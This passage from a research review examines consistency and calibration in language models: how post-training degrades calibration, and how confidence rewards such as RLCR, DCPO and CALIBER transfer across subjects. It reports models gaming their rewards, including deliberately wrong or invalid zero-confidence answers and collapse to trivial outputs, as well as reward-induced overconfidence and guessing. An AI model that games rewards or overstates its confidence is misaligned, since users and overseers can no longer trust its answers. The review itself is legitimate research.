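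|*p*(statement) + *p*(negation) − 1| / 2 and |*p*(Russian) − *p*(English)| / 2.

In the opening example, the first penalty is (0.6 + 0.5 − 1) / 2 = 0.05.

In the first experiment, half the runs collapsed into useless solutions. Some models gave every statement a probability of 0.5, which satisfies both rules, while others gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts. For the second experiment, Dragonevskiy added an anchor, a penalty on the squared gap between the model's probability and the truth for propositions with known answers. The table shows the results, averaged over ten runs for each kind of training. The first three rows give the trader's guaranteed profit per ticket.

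| Test | Before training | Trained on facts only | Facts, betting penalty and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation (trained) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Agreement between formats (trained) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Transitivity (not trained) | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |

Coherence on transitivity (if A is older than B and B is older than C, A is older than C) improved in all ten runs, although neither penalty covered it. Higher accuracy can't explain this, because the models trained only on facts were almost as accurate and became less coherent on transitivity.

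The gain over the untrained model is tiny, though, at about a fifth of a cent per $1 ticket. The larger effect was preventing the damage that training on facts alone caused. The training also used the same comparisons, such as "older than", so the model may have learned to use those words more coherently without learning anything general about logic. Dragonevskiy also interprets the result as depending on the vocabulary.

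The first experiment measured conjunction, the other untrained relation. The profit was 0.070 before training, 0.069 after training with the penalty, and 0.118 after training on facts alone. Dragonevskiy concludes that conjunction did not improve beyond noise. Half of the penalized runs had collapsed, and a model that always answers 0.5 also satisfies the conjunction rule, so the lower profit than after facts-only training may not reflect the same protection against damage.

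The conjunction results fit the theory behind the experiment, but the transitivity results do not. Dragonevskiy ranks rules by how many propositions a trader needs to exploit a violation, which is two for negation and three for conjunction or transitivity. On this theory, training against two-proposition bets should generalize to new examples of those bets but not to three-proposition rules.

A smaller change to the test gave a clearer result. Dragonevskiy repeated the training on Phi-3.5, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, and tested it on a Russian wording of negation that was absent from training. The trained model's typical profit was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 for a control. Its profit on the trained wording was almost zero, so it had learned something specific to that wording as well as something more general.

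Other recent work uses reinforcement learning with consistency rewards, but builds the comparison into one response. *VeriLogic* (2026) scores attempts to prove a claim and its negation, and checks that the verdicts fit the final answer, so a reader could spot a clash without seeing a second response. In *CC-LEARN* (2025), the model writes a program that must work on six similar questions. One version of the accuracy reward gives 0.2 for each correct answer, but only if at least four are correct. Both papers' rewards depend on correct answers, so more consistent results after training may simply reflect higher accuracy.

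A proper test would train separate copies of a model on negation, entailment, reversal and paraphrase, then test every copy on every relation and control for accuracy. None of these studies does that. *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a similar design on small networks, leaving some logical patterns out of training, and finds that patterns with negation generalize less well. The paper describes the design as needing too much compute for large reasoning models, because seven of them would have to be trained. But fine-tuning existing models takes much less compute, and Dragonevskiy's ten runs per condition show that small versions of the experiment are practical.

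### Does coherence need its own objective?

One view is that models become more coherent as they become more capable. Andrews reviews studies in which later models departed less from rational choice, and others in which extra reasoning made models' preferences more consistent. High accuracy also limits how often two answers can contradict each other. The forecasting model fits this view, since rewarding it for good individual forecasts made it more coherent on most rules.

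Pres and colleagues take the opposite view, because standard objectives score each response separately. Dragonevskiy supports them with a theorem about next-token prediction. Suppose two writers contribute equally to a body of text, and one always asserts a claim while the other always denies it. If the first writes 70% of the text in one style and 30% of the text in another, the best predictor will give the claim a probability of 0.7 in the first style and 0.3 in the second. A trader can buy the claim at $0.30 and sell it at $0.70, making $0.40 whether or not it is true. More data or a larger model only brings the predictions closer to these values.

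The theorem applies to models that imitate text, but developers train models further. If that training rewards the correct answer in both styles, a model does best by giving the same answer in both, even though the reward scores each response separately. Dragonevskiy argues that only a term comparing contexts can close the gap, but the theorem does not establish this for questions with an answer key. The experiment supports the claim better, because training on facts alone raised accuracy from 55% to 83% without making the two formats agree more.

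Larger models were not reliably more coherent in Dragonevskiy's measurements either. The average profit from disagreement between formats was 0.151 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.021 for the 3-billion one and 0.064 for the 7-billion one. The largest model's answers within a single format looked almost perfectly coherent, but some of this apparent coherence was overconfidence, because the model gave nearly all of its answers with extreme confidence. These models are small by current standards, so the result may not hold for the strongest models.

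The evidence so far suggests that improving a model's individual answers removes many contradictions but can leave others or even add some. Whether a separate objective for coherence is worth using also depends on what coherence is for, since, as Andrews stresses, a coherent model can still have terrible beliefs and goals.

The question matters most where there is no answer key, as in philosophy. In a preliminary experiment posted on LessWrong, Oesterheld tested whether consistency could indicate competence there. Models rated critiques on conceptual questions, along with 398 reworded versions. Oesterheld measured inconsistency as the squared difference between a model's average ratings of a critique and its reworded version, divided by how much the model's ratings varied overall. Without that division, a model could look consistent by giving everything nearly the same rating.

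Across 32 models, the correlation between inconsistency and worse judgement was 0.38, or 0.19 with one outlier included. Oesterheld also varied the prompt and sampling temperature for GPT-5 Nano, as a crude substitute for training. The correlation across 116 such settings was 0.24, so consistency accounted for only about 6% of the variation in judgement. For Claude Haiku 3, the correlation was 0.03. Selecting for consistency on paraphrases might therefore slightly improve a model's philosophical judgement, but Oesterheld did not test whether training for consistency would.

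## Why are pretrained models calibrated, and what undoes it?

Calibration is the clearest case of a relational property that appears without its own training objective. Pretraining scores one token at a time and never compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. Yet models that have only been pretrained, called base models, are often well calibrated. The training that turns them into assistants usually makes their calibration worse.

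### Proper scoring rules

Suppose an event happens with probability *v* and a model gives it probability *q*. A scoring rule, or loss, sets a penalty that depends on *q* and on what happened. The loss is proper if the average penalty is lowest when *q* equals *v*, and strictly proper if every other value of *q* does worse. For squared error, the average penalty is

*v*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *v*)*q*² = (*q* − *v*)² + *v*(1 − *v*).

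Only the first term on the right depends on *q*, and it is zero when *q* = *v*. Pretraining uses log loss, whose average penalty is −*v* ln *q* − (1 − *v*) ln(1 − *q*). Its slope is (*q* − *v*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)), which is negative when *q* is below *v* and positive when *q* is above it, so the minimum is again at *q* = *v*.

Some reasonable-looking losses, such as absolute error, are not proper. If an event happens 70% of the time and the model gives it probability *q*, the average penalty is 0.7(1 − *q*) + 0.3*q* = 0.7 − 0.4*q*. This is lowest at *q* = 1, so the model does best by claiming certainty, even though it will be wrong 30% of the time.

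### When a proper loss is enough

The algebra shows that an ideal predictor would be calibrated, but real training searches a limited family of models and stops short of the ideal. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that minimizing a proper loss over a limited family can produce a miscalibrated model. In its example, half the cases are in class 0, spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are in class 1, spread evenly between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1, where the classes overlap, the chance of class 1 is 50%. Logistic regression can fit only a smooth S-shaped curve, which rises through the overlap instead of staying at 50%, so its predictions there are miscalibrated. Predicting 50% everywhere would be perfectly calibrated but would have a higher loss.

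Błasiok and colleagues replace the ideal with a weaker condition. For any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its probabilities would lower its expected loss. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Simply relabelling 70% as 60% would lower the squared error on those answers by 0.01 on average.

Their main theorem is an approximate version for models that are nearly calibrated. It allows only gentle adjustments, in which two nearby probabilities get nearly the same correction. Let *G* be the largest reduction in squared error that such an adjustment could achieve, and *C* the smooth calibration error, a relative of ECE that needs no bins. Then

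*C*² ≤ *G* ≤ 2*C*.

For example, if no gentle adjustment could lower the loss by more than 0.0001, *C* is at most 0.01. A similar result holds for log loss. The theorem covers yes-or-no outcomes and assumes that the loss is measured on the whole population, not on a training sample. It doesn't prove that training leaves *G* small. Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that *G* should be small in a deep network, because a few extra layers could make the adjustment, and good training would already have made that improvement.

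*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) examines the difference between population and sample. It treats calibration error on new data as the calibration error on the training data plus the gap between the two. In its experiments with image classifiers, for example on telling cars from trucks, calibration error on the training data was always close to zero, and the calibration gap was never larger than the gap in classification error. If a classifier is wrong on 2% of training images and 10% of new ones, its ECE should therefore be at most about 0.08 higher on the new images.

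One large model was trained for 100 passes over the same 10,000 images. Early in training, its ECE on new images was below 0.05, even though it misclassified more than 20% of them. As it memorized the training set, its ECE on new images rose until it was close to its error rate, as happens when a model gives every prediction nearly 100% confidence. Models trained on fresh images in each pass stayed calibrated. Carrell and colleagues present both regularities as observations that may have exceptions.

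This is a rare direct comparison between a relational property and one that a grader can judge from a single answer. Calibration carried over to held-out images at least as well as correctness did. But the new images came from the same source as the training images, so the result doesn't cover new subjects. The result helps explain why pretraining works well, since many language models see most of their training text only once and have little chance to memorize it.

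### From tokens to meanings

On a multiple-choice question, the next token is the whole answer, so a model with calibrated next-token probabilities is also calibrated on its answers. On an open-ended question, the same answer can start with different tokens, as in "Paris" and "It's Paris". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models are also calibrated on the meanings of their answers.

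One way to measure a model's semantic confidence is to sample 50 responses to each question, reduce each to its core answer, and group answers that mean the same, using a second language model where text matching is not enough. The confidence is the share of responses in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 responses give the answer "Paris", the confidence is 70%. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches how often the largest group is right. For example, across all questions with 70% confidence, the largest group should be right 70% of the time.

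Their explanation has three steps. The first is a theorem that extends the equivalence found by Błasiok and colleagues. A model has perfect semantic calibration exactly when its log loss can't be lowered by making every response in the largest group more or less likely, by an amount that depends only on the confidence. If the model says "Paris" 70% of the time, but answers given with that confidence are right 60% of the time, the adjustment that lowers the loss multiplies the probability of every "Paris" response by about 0.64 and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1.

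The second step is an assumption, that pretraining has already made any such adjustment that is easy for the model to learn.

The third step concerns which adjustments are easy. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting before the answer is on the page. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the adjusted probability of a token is proportional to its original probability times

1 + (*m* − 1)*g*,

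where *m* is the multiplier (0.64 in the example) and *g* is the chance that the response will end up in the largest group if this token comes next. A token that commits the response to Paris has *g* = 1, so its factor is 0.64. A token that rules Paris out has *g* = 0 and a factor of 1. The calculation is simple for a model that can already estimate *g*. The theorem shows that such a model could represent the adjustment easily, but not that training would find it.

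The theory therefore predicts semantic calibration when a base model can estimate, before it starts writing, how its responses will divide among the possible answers. The model doesn't need to know which answer is right. This condition is plausible for trivia, but not for a maths problem that the model solves by chain-of-thought reasoning (writing out its working), because the working produces the answer. The theory makes no prediction for models trained with other losses. It also assumes that the questions resemble the pretraining data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on questions about common misconceptions, where a model that matches human text will often repeat the mistake.

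### Model size, reasoning and preference training

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and maths questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence. Even models with under a billion parameters were calibrated, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. But earlier studies of multiple-choice questions found better calibration in larger models, so this result may be specific to semantic confidence.

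Chain-of-thought reasoning broke calibration on maths, and it made base models underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest majority of responses gave it. If 60% of the responses to each problem are right and the rest make different mistakes, the most common answer is always right but has a confidence of only 60%. That confidence still matches the accuracy of a single response, which is what a user usually reads, so this failure is less worrying than overconfidence.

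To test the mechanism more directly, the researchers trained small adapters on five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's own final answers from the question alone. Calibration tended to be poor where the adapter predicted poorly. This supports the theory, though there were only 15 combinations of model and response style, and most of the bad cases involved chain-of-thought.

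They also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The version trained with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses log loss.

Other measurements suggest that supervised fine-tuning harms calibration too. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 7B on trivia after each stage of post-training. The model's ECE was 0.163 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after reinforcement learning, so most of the final error was present after the first stage. The paper measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in a response, which also depends on how the model spreads probability across different wordings of an answer. This may account for some of the disagreement. Another possible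 reason is that a proper loss calibrates a model to the data it trains on. Fine-tuning responses are often written in a uniform, confident style, and a model can fit them well without its confidence matching its success rate on trivia.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the effect of post-training from the effect of the chat format, the markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant turns. The table gives ECE on MMLU.

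| Model | Base | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training accounts for over 80% of the average increase, even though it also made every model more accurate. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then showed each model a possible answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. Depending on how they asked, average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn than when it appeared in the user's. This is a failure of invariance, because who gives an answer doesn't affect whether it is correct.

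### Why rewarding correct answers removes the pressure

Developers have good reason to change a calibrated base model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the pressure towards calibration also leads to false statements. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could use to work them out. A base model that avoided these errors would be miscalibrated.

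The usual reinforcement-learning reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Consider a group of questions that a model cannot tell apart, where answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right otherwise. If the model gives A with probability *q*, its average reward is

0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*,

which is highest at *q* = 1. Log loss would be lowest at *q* = 0.6. Reinforcement learning therefore raises accuracy from 52% to 60%, because the model stops giving the less likely answer, but it also raises the model's confidence to 100%. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) likewise notes that this kind of training can put most of the probability on a single output.

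DPO uses a log loss on predictions of which of two responses a labeller prefers. Suppose answer A is right 60% of the time, answer B is right the other 40%, and labellers always prefer the right answer, so A wins 60% of the comparisons. At the minimum of the loss, the odds of the model giving A over B are the original odds multiplied by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). With the common setting β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 58, so a model that began by giving A 60% of the time ends up giving it about 99% of the time. Its answers are then badly calibrated, even though the loss is proper for predicting preferences.

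A reward for correctness also doesn't depend on any confidence the model states, so it does nothing to correct a mistaken percentage. It also discourages the model from admitting ignorance. If "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, then guessing never scores worse than abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues note. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. Human feedback can make overconfidence worse, because the models used to score responses often give higher scores to confident ones, right or wrong, according to evidence cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues.

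Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that maximizing accuracy and minimizing calibration error require conflicting changes to a model's weights, so they train for each objective separately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) tests another remedy, in which the model states its confidence and the reward includes a squared-error penalty on that confidence.

Post-training doesn't seem to erase the information that calibration needs. When Tan and colleagues had the base version of OLMo 2 score the fully trained model's trivia answers, ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.027. A linear map from the trained model's final activations to those of the base model did nearly as well (0.031), and such maps worked about equally well on question sets they had not been fitted to. However, the base model's ECE was 0.230 on another question set. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness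 Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a direction in a base model's activations that controls stated confidence also works in the post-trained version. Much of the miscalibration may therefore come from how the model turns its internal signal into an answer.

### Relations without a proper loss

A single-answer loss can produce calibration because each answer can be compared with an outcome. Consistency and non-sycophancy depend on how answers compare with each other, and training with log loss on human text can make a model less consistent and more sycophantic. For example, the best predictor of Dragonevskiy's two disagreeing writers is perfectly calibrated to their text but gives contradictory answers. Similarly, if people in the training text tend to agree with whoever they are answering, a calibrated predictor will be more likely to agree with a user who has stated an opinion.

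Having an answer key removes much of this conflict. This is because a proper loss on the truth is lowest when the model keeps its probability the same after seeing an opinion that carries no evidence. But questions like the Reddit verdicts have no answer key, and the standard for honesty across contexts is the model's own belief, which training may change.

Unlike many consistency functions, a proper loss also penalizes useless solutions. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of its questions and 50% of the time on the rest. Stating 70% confidence on every question gives an average squared error of 0.21, while stating 90% on the first half and 50% on the second lowers it to 0.17.

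## Does trained calibration carry over to new subjects and new ways of stating confidence?

Rewarding correct answers does not train a model to state its confidence accurately, so several research groups have added stated confidence to the reward or to the fine-tuning data. Calibration is convenient for studying transfer because developers can train it on one subject and measure it on another with the same scores. In most of these experiments, discrimination improved on new subjects, while calibration improved on some and got worse on others.

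### A reward for stating the right confidence

In RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the method of *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model answers a question, writes an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

For an answer that has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

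*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is zero when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. With *p* = 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, stating 1.0 earns 0.40, and stating 0.5 earns 0.45. Stating *p* earns *p*² on average, which grows with *p*, so the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

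Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. If log loss replaces the squared error, stating the true probability *p* of being correct gives an expected reward of *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is negative whenever *p* is below about 0.65. A wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of 0, so on hard questions the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose. Squared error avoids this because its penalty is never more than 1, the reward for being right.

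The paper tests this with a guessing game in which the model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options, then either predicts the next draw or gives an invalid answer with zero confidence. The version trained with log loss learned to give the invalid answer nearly every time, so its accuracy was 0 and its expected calibration error (ECE) was perfect. The version trained with squared error predicted 34.4% of draws correctly, with an ECE of 0.02. The log-loss version did not collapse in this way on ordinary questions, so the risk of collapse depends on the data.

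Squared error also fails if the developer drops the reward for correctness. A model trained that way soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. A proper loss penalizes uninformative confidence when the answers are fixed, but this model could also choose its answers.

### From one subject to others

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested the model on six other question sets.

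| Test | Accuracy after RLCR | ECE untrained | ECE after correctness-only training | ECE after RLCR | AUROC untrained | AUROC after RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (trained) | 62% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 61% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
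| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 45% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

Correctness-only training left AUROC at 0.50 on every test, because the model stated close to 100% confidence on almost every question. RLCR raised AUROC on all six new tests, though the rise on GPQA is small enough to be noise. Average ECE on the new tests was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after correctness-only training and 0.21 after RLCR.

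The average hides that the trained model is mostly underconfident on CommonsenseQA and mostly overconfident on SimpleQA. On CommonsenseQA it is right 91% of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of its ECE of 0.30. On SimpleQA it is right 12% of the time, so underconfidence can account for at most 0.12 of its ECE of 0.34. The model's confidence evidently changed less than the difficulty did when the subject changed.

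Lowering every stated confidence by 20 percentage points can add 0.20 to ECE, but it leaves AUROC unchanged as long as the answers stay in the same order of confidence. The untrained model's perfect ECE on CommonsenseQA is probably a coincidence, since the model was highly confident on most subjects and happened to be right on this one.

The researchers also tried getting confidence scores from a second 7-billion-parameter model, trained to predict whether each answer from the correctness-only model was right. On HotpotQA, this classifier's AUROC of 0.66 was nearly as high as RLCR's, but on the new subjects it fell to 0.58, against 0.68 for RLCR. When both methods trained on maths instead, the classifier had a higher AUROC than RLCR on maths (0.78 against 0.67) but a lower one on other subjects (0.55 against 0.60). A method's results on its training subject therefore did not reliably indicate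 how well it would transfer.

One proposed reason is that a model judging its own answers can use the internal representations that produced them. Another is that its confidence has to keep adapting during training as its accuracy improves. Neither explanation has been tested directly. The written analysis accounts for only part of the benefit, because when the researchers told the model to skip the analysis, RLCR's ECE on new subjects rose only from 0.21 to 0.26.

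In one of the maths runs, an unwanted single-output behaviour spread to other subjects. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning followed by RLCR, the model was better calibrated on those subjects than with RLCR alone (an ECE of 0.18 against 0.25), but its accuracy fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. It often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field, as if every question were a maths problem. Adding one line to the prompt to warn against this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

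### Learning confidence from repeated answers

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on three subjects: general knowledge from a college-level multiple-choice exam, school maths, and trivia. The tests on new subjects covered medicine, law and common misconceptions.

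To make the training data, they sampled ten answers to each question and counted how many matched the most common one. They then looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were right. On the college-level exam, for example, answers with eight out of ten in agreement might be right only 35% of the time. The model trained on its own most common answer, followed by that accuracy as its stated confidence, with a little random noise added. It therefore learned no new facts, and its accuracy barely changed.

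On new questions from the training subjects, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell by 0.57 on average and its AUROC rose by 0.17. On the new subjects, training on all three sources lowered ECE by only 0.03 and raised AUROC by 0.05.

The contrast in ECE exaggerates how much calibration was lost on new subjects. For the trained subjects, Steyvers and colleagues had removed some of the questions on which all ten answers agreed, from both the training and the test sets. That lowered accuracy and made the untrained model look extremely overconfident, with an ECE of 0.75 on school maths. They did not do this for the medical and misconception questions. The starting ECE on the three new subjects averaged 0.22, so it could not have fallen by 0.57.

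The table shows results on the new subjects for three versions of GPT-4.1-mini. One was trained to state a number, one to compare two questions, and one to do both.

| Subject and measure | Untrained | Trained on numbers | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, ECE | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Law, ECE | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Misconceptions, ECE | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
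| Medicine, AUROC | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law, AUROC | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Misconceptions, AUROC | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

Training on numbers improved discrimination on all three subjects but made calibration worse on misconceptions, much as RLCR did on CommonsenseQA. The correction from agreement to accuracy may be the cause. Most questions in the college-level exam have ten options, while the misconception questions have two, so a level of agreement that corresponds to 35% accuracy on the exam could correspond to much higher accuracy on the misconception questions.

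A second experiment supports this. When Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini to report its agreement without the correction, its AUROC on the training subjects was about the same, but its ECE was 0.27 higher. This suggests that the discrimination came from learning to report agreement, and most of the calibration came from the correction. A model could report agreement the same way on a new subject, but the right correction depends on how hard the new questions are.

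### From stating a number to comparing two questions

In the comparison task, the model saw two questions, predicted which one it was more likely to get right, and then answered both. It was trained to choose the question on which its ten sampled answers agreed more. Both tasks therefore used the same evidence about the model's uncertainty but differed in how the model had to report it.

Neither kind of training reliably helped with the other task. After training on comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini's stated numbers were no better calibrated on average, and their AUROC fell by 0.02. After training on numbers, its ability to pick the question with more agreement also fell by 0.02, and its ability to pick the question it would answer correctly did not change. Llama showed similarly little transfer.

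This result helps show whether training improved the model's internal estimate of how likely it is to be right or the step that turns this estimate into a report. If training had improved a shared estimate, both the numbers and the comparisons should have improved. Training on numbers also raised AUROC, which simply rescaling the model's confidence can't do because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged. The model must have learned to put more of its information into the number, without becoming better at using that information in a comparison. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that it learned two distinct routines.

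The two tasks also differ in timing, which complicates that conclusion. The model states its number after giving an answer, but it compares the questions before answering either. Some of the failure may occur because the model has to judge answers it hasn't given yet. Asking for a number before the answer, or for a comparison after both answers, would show which difference matters.

Training on both tasks gave GPT-4.1-mini broader gains. Compared with training on numbers alone, it lowered ECE on the new subjects by 0.04 and raised AUROC by 0.03. It also improved the model's comparisons. Llama's stated numbers improved by similar amounts, but its comparisons became worse than after training on comparisons alone. Joint training probably also used more examples in total, which could explain some of the benefit. Even so, Pres and colleagues' analogy with instruction tuning would predict this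 kind of result.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* also tests transfer across formats. The model was first trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. It was then told never to abstain and asked to state its confidence as a number. On HotpotQA its ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.37 after correctness-only training and 0.03 after RLCR. Its AUROC was 0.61, about halfway between the other two. Learning when to abstain thus gave the model some ability to rank its answers by how likely they were to be right, but little ability to state accurate confidence levels. That makes sense, because the abstention reward only teaches the model whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%.

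RLCR also made a model's confidence in different answers to the same question more coherent. If only one answer can be right, the model's confidence in its different answers should add up to no more than 100%. Otherwise, someone could sell it a set of bets that is sure to lose money (a Dutch book). The researchers sampled several responses to each question and added up the average confidence for each distinct answer. On HotpotQA, the totals clustered around 100%. On other subjects, they were usually too high, though closer to 100% than after correctness-only training. The reward scores each response separately, so this coherence is a by-product of calibration, and it weakened on new subjects as calibration did.

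### What the confidence should predict

RLCR compares each stated confidence with a single outcome, right or wrong, which is a noisy target. If a model samples eight answers to a question and six are right, 75% is a steadier estimate of its chance of success. But using 75% as the target for all eight answers does not train the model to be less confident in the two wrong ones.

Ma and colleagues, who argued that accuracy and calibration require conflicting changes to a model's weights, combine the two targets in a method called DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization). It applies a reward for correctness only to the reasoning and a reward for matching the target only to the stated confidence. The conflict they describe arises in overconfident models. Such a model can lower its average confidence by giving fewer of the answers it is most confident in, but this reduces accuracy because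 those answers are more often right. RLCR's theorem is compatible with this because it describes the best possible model, not how a model changes during training.

On five maths benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128 after DCPO, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 after RLCR. The lower accuracy may not be due to RLCR itself, because correctness-only training also fell from 60.4% to 57.4% when the model had to state a confidence as well as an answer, a drop that DCPO avoided.

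DCPO measures the gap between confidence and target by absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If the target is an equal mix of the answer's correctness (1 or 0) and the success rate, it is 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. The average absolute error is then lowest when the model always states 0.85, rather than the calibrated 0.70. With correctness alone as the target, it would be lowest at 1, so mixing in the success rate reduces the overconfidence but doesn't remove it.

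Ma and colleagues trained and tested on maths, then trained and tested on programming, so their results show transfer to new benchmarks but not to new subjects. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on maths and tested them on other subjects. They used simplified versions of several methods, including DCPO, with the same data and algorithm for each. Their version of DCPO uses squared error and does not separate the updates, so it tests the mixed target but not the main idea behind DCPO.

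Their own method, CALIBER, has the model state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. The first is trained on the model's success rate for that question, and the second on whether that particular answer was right. The table gives ECE and then AUROC for the 30-billion-parameter model, using the second confidence for CALIBER.

| Method | When the model states its confidence, and the target | Maths (trained) | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
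|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No target | 0.162 / 0.528 | 0.400 / 0.503 | 0.418 / 0.509 | 0.942 / 0.506 |
| RLCR | After; this answer | 0.029 / 0.807 | 0.130 / 0.618 | 0.144 / 0.808 | 0.437 / 0.670 |
| COREA-lite | After; success rate | 0.039 / 0.787 | 0.090 / 0.733 | 0.183 / 0.868 | 0.492 / 0.683 |
| DCPO-lite | After; mix of both | 0.027 / 0.811 | 0.100 / 0.697 | 0.119 / 0.839 | 0.374 / 0.599 |
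| CoCA-lite | Before; success rate | 0.023 / 0.508 | 0.190 / 0.571 | 0.183 / 0.495 | 0.756 / 0.487 |
| CALIBER | Both times; success rate, then this answer | 0.022 / 0.797 | 0.025 / 0.731 | 0.111 / 0.857 | 0.399 / 0.673 |

CoCA-lite learned calibration without discrimination. Its ECE on maths is almost the best in the table, but its AUROC is at chance. Its accuracy on the four tests was 82.8%, 61.4%, 62.1% and 4.9%. A model that stated 80.5% confidence on every question would have ECEs of 0.023, 0.191, 0.184 and 0.756, which almost exactly match the measured values. CoCA-lite apparently learned little more than the average difficulty of its training problems, so its calibration failed when the difficulty changed.

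For the four methods in which the model states its confidence after answering, some discrimination transferred from maths to trivia and science, but calibration transferred less evenly. On SimpleQA, where the models were right only about 5% of the time, they remained badly overconfident under every method. RLCR may also have reduced the larger model's ability on new subjects, because the model's accuracy on GPQA was 42.8% after RLCR, against 59.9% after correctness-only training.

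Finlay and colleagues tested whether the pairing of targets matters by swapping them, so that the first confidence was trained on the individual answer and the second on the success rate. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the swap made almost no difference to ECE on maths (0.024 swapped, 0.028 in the original). On the new subjects, it raised ECE from 0.093 to 0.123 on GPQA, from 0.082 to 0.128 on TriviaQA and from 0.296 to 0.529 on SimpleQA. Two models with nearly identical calibration on the training subject can therefore differ a good deal on other subjects. Most of the gaps were larger in the 30-billion-parameter model, but that comparison is less clean because the swapped version spent 400 of its 500 training steps in a first stage with only one confidence target, while CALIBER spent 100.

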